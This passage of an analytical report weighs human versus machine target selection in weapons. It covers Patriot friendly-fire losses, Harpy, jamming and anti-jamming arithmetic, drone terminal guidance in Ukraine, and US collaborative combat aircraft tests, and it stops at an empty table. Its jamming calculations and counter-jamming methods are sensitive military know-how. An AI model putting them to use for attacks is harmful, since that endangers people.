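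The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. The loss of two friendly aircraft works out to about one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot made only eleven attacks, nine on real ballistic missiles and two on friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its attacks were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

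Both figures are correct. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, software that hardly ever misidentifies an aircraft can still direct a large share of its attacks at the wrong targets. The Defense Science Board also judged that Patriot succeeded against eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. The largely automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews were working under some of the busiest friendly air traffic in the world.

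### What changed

Immediately after the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came. The Air Force still held firing authority when he wrote in 2017.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in exercises. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of radar tracks, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. These measures would give operators more information to act on without requiring them to react faster.

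Training was a harder problem. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the courses had not become much longer, and that soldiers still left the job before they were really good at it. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

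Hawley is pessimistic about supervision in general. When an Army general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", he largely answered that people are very bad at this. With a poorly trained crew, he writes, an automated weapon is in practice fully automated. He still supports automatic fire against a large ballistic missile attack, where operators who try to control each launch could be overwhelmed.

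### Mistakes with people in charge

Leaving the decision to fire to a human does not guarantee that the target is correct either. In 1988 the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes ordered an attack on an airliner that his crew had mistaken for an Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses this case and the Patriot losses to argue that the causes can lie years earlier, in how the armed forces develop and buy their software.

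The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake in December 2024, when they fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

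Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) details the findings. The IFF system had been faulty for weeks, and Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share what they detect, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over without knowing about the IFF fault. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute of each other.

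The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to poor joint training and cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. It does not mention an automatic launch, so the case is not evidence that automatic fire failed. But the incident closely resembles the Tornado shootdown. In both cases, a friendly aircraft was returning home without IFF identification, communications were poor, and the firing crew expected missiles. Requiring a person's approval does little good if that person has the same wrong information as the machine.

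Holding fire can also be deadly. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). The same month, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, though all six crew members survived. Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) gives no cause, and it is too early to blame either automation or people. But making it harder to fire on friendly aircraft may also let more drones through.

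### Harpy and the step from defence to attack

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small drone with a warhead. It circles over an area, sometimes for hours, until it detects the signal of an enemy air-defence radar, then dives into the radar. Before launch, the crew sets the area and the types of radar to look for. Nobody approves the specific radar it attacks, so this is a pre-authorised attack by a fully autonomous weapon. An ordinary anti-radiation missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot fires it at a radar that the aircraft has already located.

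Harpy is closer to a combat aircraft than Phalanx is, because it searches for targets over enemy territory. Its targets are easy to recognise, since few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar. But the signal does not show whether the radar is in a desert or beside a block of flats, and it may not show who owns the radar. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, for example, so a Harpy crew on either side would have to choose a search area away from its own batteries.

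Harpy needs full autonomy because it has no link to an operator, not because it must act quickly. It can circle for hours, so it could often wait a minute for an answer. The same company's later Harop has both a link and a camera, so that a person can pick the target.

### What carries over to combat aircraft

Defensive weapons with full autonomy are tolerable largely because of where and when crews use them. Their targets are recognisable, few civilians are nearby, the weapon covers a fixed place that the crew knows, and automatic fire is on for only a short period. (US policy also makes allowances for defensive systems of this kind.) The examples meet these conditions to very different degrees:

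| Condition | Ship's gun at sea | Patriot in 2003 | Harpy | Jet attacking over enemy territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable targets | Usually | Ballistic missiles yes, anti-radiation missiles no | By type, but not always by owner | Active radars yes, most vehicles no |
| Few civilians | Usually | Mostly, but thousands of friendly flights | Depends on where the radar stands | Often not |
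| Fixed place | A small circle around the ship | Yes | No, but the crew sets limits | No |
| Short period | Minutes or hours | Weeks | Hours | Hours |

Operating for only a few hours is also less reassuring for a jet than for a ship. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 900 km in an hour, so what its commander knew about one valley at take-off may be useless in the next valley.

Patriot's misidentification problem is worse for a jet attacking targets on the ground. Suppose a region contains one missile launcher and 4,000 civilian trucks, and the jet's software mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. If it examines them all, it will mark about four trucks and, at best, one launcher. That may be an excellent result if a person then checks the five pictures, but with full autonomy, four of the five attacks would hit civilians.

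Waiting also has different consequences. If Phalanx holds fire, the missile hits the ship a few seconds later. A jet that holds fire may let the launcher escape or shoot, which can be serious, but the jet can often circle and look again. Commanders usually choose when to send an attacking aircraft, whereas a ship's crew cannot choose when it is attacked.

Air combat fits the precedent of automatic defensive weapons better than ground attack. Kreuzer argued that early in a war, in airspace closed to civilian traffic, most of what a jet meets may be military. The jet would still need a reliable way to recognise its own side, and that recognition failed over Kuwait in 2003 and in the Red Sea in 2024.

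A jet defending itself against an incoming missile is the closest match to Phalanx. The missile is fast, has nobody aboard and leaves only seconds to respond, so the argument for letting Phalanx fire automatically applies almost unchanged. A designer could let the jet release decoys or fire a small interceptor by itself, and still require a person to choose every aircraft, vehicle and building the jet attacks.

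## Jammed and lost radio links

Harpy attacks radars without human approval because it has no link to an operator. Any remotely controlled weapon can also be cut off from its operator if an enemy jams the link, a hill blocks it, or the crew switches it off to stay hidden. Engineers in Ukraine have found several ways to leave the choice of target with a person when this happens. Advocates of full autonomy conclude instead that a weapon cut off from its operator is useless unless it can choose its own targets. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this claim, because both sides jam heavily and build drones by the million.

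### How a jammer drowns out the operator

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone's receiver listens to. It can be weaker than the operator's transmitter and still win, because it is usually much closer to the drone. Radio power spreads over an ever larger area as it travels, so a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If all other losses are the same for the signal and the noise, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver is:

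J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) ÷ (transmitter power × transmitter gain) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its power towards the drone, and both distances run to the drone.

Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 1 km from it, and both use the same power and the same type of antenna. The drone then receives (10 ÷ 1)² = 100 times as much noise as signal. To make the two equal, the operator would have to replace a 1-watt transmitter with a 100-watt one.

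The distances in Ukraine are often worse for the operator. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. At 250 metres, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1,600. Russian forces also run large jammers that cover much wider areas, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces complained that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones.

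The calculation has to be done separately for each direction, because orders travel to the drone and video travels back to the operator. The operator's receiver is 10 km from the drone and, if the jammer is on the far side of the drone, 11 km from the jammer. At equal power, the jamming-to-signal ratio at that receiver is only about 0.8. In this example, the operator could lose control of the drone and still see where it is going.

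### Keeping the link

An operator can lower the ratio with a directional antenna. If it concentrates ten times as much power towards the drone, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. If the drone also has an antenna that receives ten times as well from the operator behind it as from the jammer ahead, the ratio falls to 1. Keeping both antennas pointed the right way is difficult while the drone turns.

More elaborate antennas combine several elements to cancel out noise from particular directions. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports that Russia has moved from four-element to 16-element antennas on its glide bombs, and that jamming a 32-element receiver would take interference from at least 32 directions at once. These antennas protect satellite navigation, but the same principle works for a control link. Journalists at Texty.org.ua found that in one area in 2025, the bombs hit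 the tree lines where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as chance would predict, and in another area in 2026, between nearly two and 3.5 times as often. Because the areas were different, the antennas may not explain all of the improvement.

Frequency hopping makes the jammer waste its power. The radio switches frequency many times a second, in a sequence shared only by the two ends of the link, so a jammer that cannot follow has to spread its power across the whole band. If the link uses a hundredth of the band at any moment, only a hundredth of the noise gets in. That would cut the ratio of noise to signal from 100 to 1, but at close range it would cut it only from 1,600 to 16.

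The X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, did badly in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies, a design based on US military requirements from the early 2010s that assumed little jamming. Another American company, Shield AI, had more success with the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone with frequency hopping and stronger links. According to CSIS, a V-BAT first passed a test against seven jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then flew one 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. CSIS based this account on conversations with the manufacturer. Still, the task closely resembled finding the launcher in the valley, and the drone could do it without choosing what to attack.

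A relay shortens the distance the signal has to cover. With a second drone 2 km from the first, the ratio in the original example falls from 100 to 4, and the relay can also pass the signal over hills. In a mesh network, every drone passes on the others' messages, so losing one doesn't necessarily break the connection. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia now uses mesh networks and cameras on long-range attack drones to hit targets in Kyiv precisely.

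Sending less data also helps. The theoretical capacity of a noisy channel is its bandwidth multiplied by log₂(1 + S/J). For a bandwidth of 10 MHz and a J/S of 100, that is about 140 kilobits a second. Real radios get much less, and live video usually needs several megabits a second. But an order such as "attack", "wait" or "return" takes fewer than 100 bits, so it may get through when remote piloting is impossible.

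These measures are easier to fit on a combat jet than on a small quadcopter. In an example with assumed figures, the controller is in a fighter 50 km from the uncrewed jet, and a ground jammer 25 km from the jet has 100 times the fighter's power. The ratio of jamming to signal is 100 × (50 ÷ 25)² = 400. If directional antennas and frequency hopping each cut the ratio by a factor of 100, it falls to 0.04 and the link works with a wide margin. At 5 km from the jammer, with the same equipment and the fighter still 50 km away, the ratio is 1 and the link may fail. The jet could therefore lose contact during the most dangerous part of its flight, after keeping it for most of the way there.

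### Transmitting gives away a position

A radio link can be dangerous to use even when nobody jams it. Two receivers some distance apart can locate a transmitter by each measuring the direction of its signal and finding where the two lines cross. Encryption hides a message's content but not where it was sent from. An operator near the front who transmits for too long may attract artillery fire, and a stealthy jet that transmits video becomes easier to detect. This is why Byrnes wanted his imagined fighter to be able to switch off its data link.

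Receiving a signal, however, does not reveal a jet's position. A jet can keep its transmitter off and still receive an order to come home, or permission to attack something that another aircraft has found. It has to transmit only if a person needs to see what its own sensors have picked up. At one megabit a second, a 12-kilobyte picture takes a tenth of a second to send, and a narrow beam makes such a short burst hard, though not impossible, to detect.

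*Autonomous UAS* (Palmer, 2010), a staff college paper by a US Air Force major, discusses cutting the link for another reason, to prevent hacking. Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch live video from American drones, but never took control of one. Palmer accepts that a drone with no link would be safe from hackers, but points out that the Air Force could then not call off an attack or send the drone to a different target. For the problem in Iraq, encrypting the video would have been a much smaller step than cutting the link.

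### What a machine can do when the link drops

Suppose the uncrewed jet loses its link on the way to the valley. Its designers could have given it any of these instructions:

| Instruction | Who selects the target | Full autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No attack | No |
| Circle or hold course until the link comes back | No attack | No |
| Finish the attack on a launcher that a person picked | A person | No |
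| Attack any launcher of this type in the valley before midnight | The machine, within limits a person set | Yes |
| Look for anything else worth attacking | The machine | Yes |

The jet becomes fully autonomous when it may attack a launcher that no person has selected. A pre-authorised attack of this kind is still much narrower than permission to attack whatever the software thinks worthwhile. (The US directive of 2012 told designers to prevent semi-autonomous weapons from taking this step when they lose their link.)

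Returning is the safest instruction, but it lets an enemy protect a launcher just by switching on a jammer. Waiting works if the jet has fuel and nobody is shooting at it. Finishing a chosen attack gives up much less, provided a person saw the target before the link failed.

It can be hard to tell whether software is following the target a person chose or selecting a new one. Suppose a person picks a truck, the link drops, and the truck disappears under some trees. If a similar truck comes out two seconds later at the same speed, software can reasonably treat it as the same one. If three trucks leave a village ten minutes later and the software picks one, it has selected a target. A specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* suggests that an operator could guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone would search for and identify the target alone. That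 may be full autonomy even if the area is only a few hundred metres across. The same specialist thinks it is too early for fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that flies 200 km by itself could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

None of this is a problem for fixed targets, since a person can choose a refinery or a bridge before take-off. Ukrainian long-range drones cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. According to CSIS, they follow routes that often have more than 1,000 waypoints, and find their position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data. The crew of one type, the Lyutyi, gets a 15-to-20-page plan covering the mission minute by minute. The Lyutyi's final approach is still mainly manual, even on a target 1,250 km away. Officials would not say how the crew keeps contact, but it seems that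 software can fly the drone across the jammed strip and a person can take over again beyond it.

A lost link is therefore an argument for full autonomy only in attacks on targets that nobody could select beforehand, such as vehicles, mobile launchers and other aircraft. Even then, the argument holds only if nobody had a chance to pick the target before the link failed and waiting would do too much harm.

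### Terminal guidance on small drones

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually into the target. They often miss. The reasons CSIS gives include jamming, signal delays of two to three seconds, bad weather, moving targets and the difficulty of flying the drones.

The Earth's curvature can also break the radio link. If the operator's antenna is 3 metres high and the drone is 20 km away, the drone drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 10 metres, even over flat ground. The pilot can therefore lose control in the last seconds of the dive without any jamming. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report, a pilot with the call sign Mex says he hit what appeared to be a tank at about that distance and could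 not have reached it without AI guidance.

Terminal guidance takes over just before the link becomes unreliable. CSIS describes how this works with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. The pilot enters a PIN, so that anyone who captures the drone cannot use the targeting function.
2. During the flight, the screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. A value of zero decibels means that noise and signal are equally strong. (The jammer in the first example would push it to −20.)
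3. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot switches on a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
4. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the system onto it.
5. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target in the picture and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

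A drone with either system is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target. Locking on from 1 km defeats a jammer that reaches only 300 metres. But a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover that kilometre, and for the last 11 seconds, inside the jammer's range, the pilot may be unable to stop it. The American crew that steered a bomb away from a Serbian church did so three seconds before impact. If a family walked up to the target during those 11 seconds, a Ukrainian pilot might not be able to steer the drone away.

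### How much the guidance helps

People usually quote a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent without terminal guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. These figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. Some of the companies sell the equipment. Nobody randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar targets, and the better equipment may have gone to better crews. A hit also means landing within a "reasonable" distance, which can disable a tank without destroying it.

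The report's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It says guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but going from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent makes success 3.5 to 8 times as likely. Its claim that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine fits these rates better. A hit takes five to ten drones on average at 10–20 per cent, and fewer than one and a half at 70–80 per cent.

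Highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so the improvement over them is between about 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the larger gain may come from helping mediocre pilots to aim, which cannot be separated from the effect of jamming in these figures. Even if the true gain is only a doubling, that is a large improvement for $100, and it does not require the machine to choose a target.

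Terminal guidance was rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million, or about 0.5 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, but the estimate does not show how many got it.

Such drones had become common by July 2026, according to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. Small FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the contested zone. Axe does not say how many drones have AI targeting. Litnarovych, relaying a British report from May 2026 in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, says machine vision handles the last several hundred metres of an attack.

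It is less clear who picks the trucks in the long-range attacks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But a specialist told UNN that AI now helps with "target selection and recognition" in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show. That could mean that the software suggests a truck to an operator, or that it is fully autonomous and picks one itself after the link is lost.

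### Russia's V2U

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Russia kept using them despite civilian casualties.

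Reports differ on whether the V2U has a control link. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that an operator can also fly the V2U like an ordinary FPV drone. Both reports could be right, since the Russians seem to have changed the design over time. Calibre Defence also thinks the software could recognise tanks and howitzers fairly easily but would struggle with civilian vehicles. Both armies use these to reach the front, and a van carrying soldiers looks like any other van unless someone sees them get in.

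In May 2025, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By comparison, Russia plans to produce 3.5 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 9,600 a day. The V2U shows that an army under heavy jamming may be willing to let a cheap drone choose its own targets, but without a hit rate, we can't tell whether this works better than having the drone lock onto a target that a person chose.

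### Drones on a cable

Jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, because commands and video travel as light through a thin glass cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The connection also holds when the drone drops below the horizon, so the pilot keeps a sharp picture until impact and can break off the attack at any time. The drone also sends out no radio signal that could reveal it.

Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that such drones make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Other units probably use fewer. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but gives no source. Russia has begun to use cables on the Molniya, a larger winged drone. Beskrestnov says the cabled Molniyas fly at about 50 metres and reach 30 km into Ukrainian territory, according to Слово и дело's *«Флэш» заявил,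 что на фронте рф применяет «Молнии» с управлением через оптоволокно* (2026).

For many short-range attacks, a cable solves the problem of jammed or lost radio links, and a person still makes every decision. Armies have bought these cables in large quantities, which suggests that losing a radio link does not force them to adopt full autonomy.

The cable can snag or break, and its spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so a drone with a 30 km range may need almost $1,000 worth. Some manufacturers have turned to radio control and Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. Both still rely on a human operator, but an enemy can try to jam the link.

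Cables are no use to a combat jet. At 250 metres a second, it would run out a 30 km cable in two minutes.

### Under water

Unlike aircraft, undersea vehicles are normally out of contact. The radio frequencies that drones use penetrate only centimetres of seawater. Very low frequencies reach perhaps 20 metres down, but they need enormous transmitters on shore and carry little more than short text messages.

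Sound travels much further, but only at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a ship 10 km away and the reply take 13 seconds in total. Sound also carries little data. At one kilobit a second, the 12-kilobyte picture would take a minute and a half to send, and anyone listening could hear the transmission. An undersea vehicle that has to work for days or weeks must therefore navigate, avoid obstacles and manage its battery by itself.

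The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists intermittent communications among the difficulties that autonomy can reduce. In its example of mine clearance, an autonomous vehicle searched for the mines, but the Navy disposed of them with another vehicle, which people operated remotely from a crewed ship. Mines stay where they are, so the searching vehicle could report their positions hours later and the Navy could still find them.

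Torpedoes are closer to the fibre-optic drone. A heavy torpedo such as the American Mk 48 trails a wire through which the submarine's crew can steer it. If the wire breaks, the torpedo can continue using its own sonar, but it stays semi-autonomous only if it carries on towards the ship the crew selected.

Full autonomy does have a precedent under water. CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, lay moored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at one without asking anybody. It needed this independence because it might wait for months with no link, and its targets were unusually easy to separate from civilians, since nearly all submarines are military. (They could still be friendly, so the Navy had to keep its own submarines away.)

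An undersea drone sent to sink surface ships would have a much harder time choosing targets, because most of those ships are civilian. There would also be less reason to let it attack without human approval. A ship moving at 10 metres a second covers only 600 metres in a minute, which may leave time for the drone to raise an antenna, send a picture and wait for an answer. Raising the antenna might reveal the drone, but firing a torpedo might reveal it too.

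## How collaborative combat aircraft share work with a pilot

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed ones, under the orders of a pilot or another operator. Software flies them and works out the tactics, while a person decides whether to fire. The Air Force hopes to avoid both a long satellite link and full autonomy by putting the controller in a nearby fighter. CCA are the most important test so far of whether an uncrewed combat jet can be effective without choosing its own targets.

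The Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. (The prototypes have a Y in front of the name, as in YFQ-44A.) Both will start with air combat. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that their mission software will at first only have to handle air-to-air weapons and communicate with crewed aircraft.

### One mission, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot and one FQ-44 have to keep enemy aircraft out of a stretch of airspace. American CCAs have not yet flown in combat, but officials and manufacturers have described enough about how they would operate to outline such a mission.

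The FQ-44 takes off at the press of a button. Flight autonomy flies it to its station, and mission autonomy handles anything more complicated, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

Once the aircraft arrives, the pilot gives it an order such as "guard this area", perhaps on a tablet in the cockpit. Officials call such orders "intent-based" because the pilot specifies only the aim. The mission software decides where to fly, where to point the radar and how to stay out of no-fly zones. It also sends the pilot what the sensors detect.

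If an unknown aircraft appears 80 km away, closing at 600 metres a second, the mission software can immediately start moving the FQ-44 into a firing position, because manoeuvring needs no approval. It can also mark the aircraft as a likely enemy and recommend an attack. A person must then confirm that the aircraft is hostile and authorise weapon release, according to conference remarks by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the programme at Air Combat Command (Aerospace America, 2026).

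The pilot can consider the request while the FQ-44 manoeuvres. If the FQ-44 needs 40 seconds to get into position and the pilot approves after 25, the approval causes no delay. But if the pilot is busy dodging a missile and answers after 70 seconds, the FQ-44 has to wait in position for 30 seconds before it can fire, and the enemy comes 18 km closer in that time.

After approval, the aircraft carries out the firing sequence itself. The AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for combat beyond visual range, steers itself towards the target in the last part of its flight. The attack is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop.

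The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that collaborative combat aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the service's most important weapons programmes, describes the aircraft as firing "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

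That phrase could cover two different orders. A pilot might select one aircraft and tell the FQ-44 to fire at it when it is 40 km away, in which case the parameters affect only the timing. The pilot might instead tell the FQ-44 to fire at any fighter that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes, which would be a pre-authorised attack with full autonomy. Borger's version of the rule excludes the second order because an operator has to confirm that each target is hostile, but the official announcement is less clear.

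If the link fails before the pilot has approved anything, the FQ-44 should return to base. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described this as the default in 2024, according to *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), an article by Browne, Harp and colleagues in the Air Force journal *Æther*.

### Software that can move between aircraft

The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately and connects them through a common standard it owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Mission software that follows the standard can command a turn, and the jet's own flight software translates that command into movements of the jet's controls. The same mission software should therefore run on an FQ-42, an FQ-44 or a later design.

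The open architecture is meant to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer depends on the original manufacturer for every change, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026). The first two mission programs to fly on the prototypes were Collins Aerospace's Sidekick and Shield AI's Hivemind.

Anduril's Tyler Gavin told the conference about a test of the standard. During one flight in February 2026, an FQ-44 prototype completed a series of tasks under Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's own mission software and repeated them. This is a manufacturer's account, but switching software in the air is a more convincing demonstration than running each program on a separate flight.

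In June 2026, the Air Force gave six companies contracts that allow it to buy their mission software. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received orders to develop theirs further. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software does what operators need, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

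The requirement for human approval before an attack is presumably part of the software, which the Air Force has deliberately made easy to replace. An update might therefore allow the same jet, with the same radar and missiles, to attack without approval. Nothing about the airframe requires human approval, so it depends on policy and on which software the Air Force installs. Easy replacement also has a safety benefit, since the Air Force could fix software that misidentifies aircraft without waiting for a new jet.

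### What the American tests have shown

General Atomics first flew its prototype in August 2025, and Anduril followed in October. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* calls both flights semi-autonomous, a term that refers here to how the aircraft flew, not to target selection.

The aircraft next flew with mission software, which FlightGlobal reports was first used on the YFQ-42A on 12 February 2026 (Sidekick) and on the YFQ-44A on 24 February (Hivemind). Sidekick controlled its aircraft for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands. General Atomics said the software carried out the commands "with high accuracy", but that description does not show how often it made mistakes.

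Even the flying still went wrong occasionally. In April a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that flights of the type stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix. In June the Air Force ordered both the YFQ-42A and Anduril's aircraft into production.

The first missile firing followed in July, when a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's Mark Shushnar, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off, its software received a target's track, an operator told it to engage, and it fired "as instructed".

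Anduril called this an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike", which overstates the test. The missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), and the target existed only as data. The test is good evidence that a person's order can pass through the aircraft to the missile, but not that the FQ-44 can find an enemy or tell one from a friend, because the software was given the target's position. The Air Force did not say where the operator was, so the test also does not show that the aircraft can be controlled from a fighter.

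In October, a pilot flying an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A drone through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot directed only one drone, according to il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22*. A year earlier, General Atomics and two partners had paid for a similar demonstration, in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an older drone, the MQ-20 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*). None of these announcements describes an F-22 pilot approving a real missile shot by a CCA, which would be the closest rehearsal for war.

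The FQ-42 fired its first missile in November, also an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Unlike the FQ-44, it carries missiles inside the fuselage. This makes it harder to detect by radar, but the missile has to drop clear of the bay before it flies away. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) calls the launch a "complex weapons shot". The complexity was mostly mechanical, and the company did not say who authorised the launch.

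Less publicised flights at Eglin Air Force Base show more about how people and software work together. The base uses two XQ-58 drones, made by the American company Kratos, as stand-ins for CCAs. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who helps to run the tests, told the conference that they began with navigation and safety checks and moved on to one-on-one interceptions beyond visual range. In the most advanced test he described, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s.

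Some of the programs on these flights followed fixed rules, while others had learned by trial and error in simulation. All of them had to request permission before a simulated shot. The team also found that cockpit displays need to show what the software will do next. McMullen said that connecting the software to old aircraft and radio links had been harder than creating it. He wants crews to be able to find out after a flight why a program made a decision, as they would by questioning a pilot, but this is difficult when nobody can read the program's reasoning.

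The US Navy tried a similar division of work on 11 December 2025. Two BQM-177A target drones flew under Hivemind off California, while a virtual F/A-18 led the mission and ordered them to defend patrol areas. Southern Maryland News Net reported that the drones responded as ordered when two simulated enemies approached. A Navy official called this the first flight of a "fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the operator's visual range, meaning that it flew the mission by itself. The drones received their tasks from a mission leader and attacked no real targets, so the flight did not test full autonomy in choosing targets.

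The Air Force's plans for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) have grown faster than the evidence for them. In June 2026 it intended to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that in September, Secretary Troy Meink announced that at least 500 would be in service by 2032. Going from 150 aircraft at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032 would require adding about 117 a year. Anduril says its Ohio factory can build up to 150 a year, so that rate is plausible if the program is funded. Congress had not yet approved the first large purchase when Meink spoke, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*.

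### What other countries have fired

Turkey and Australia both shot down real target drones before either American CCA fired a missile.

| Aircraft | Date | Missile and target | Who approved the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
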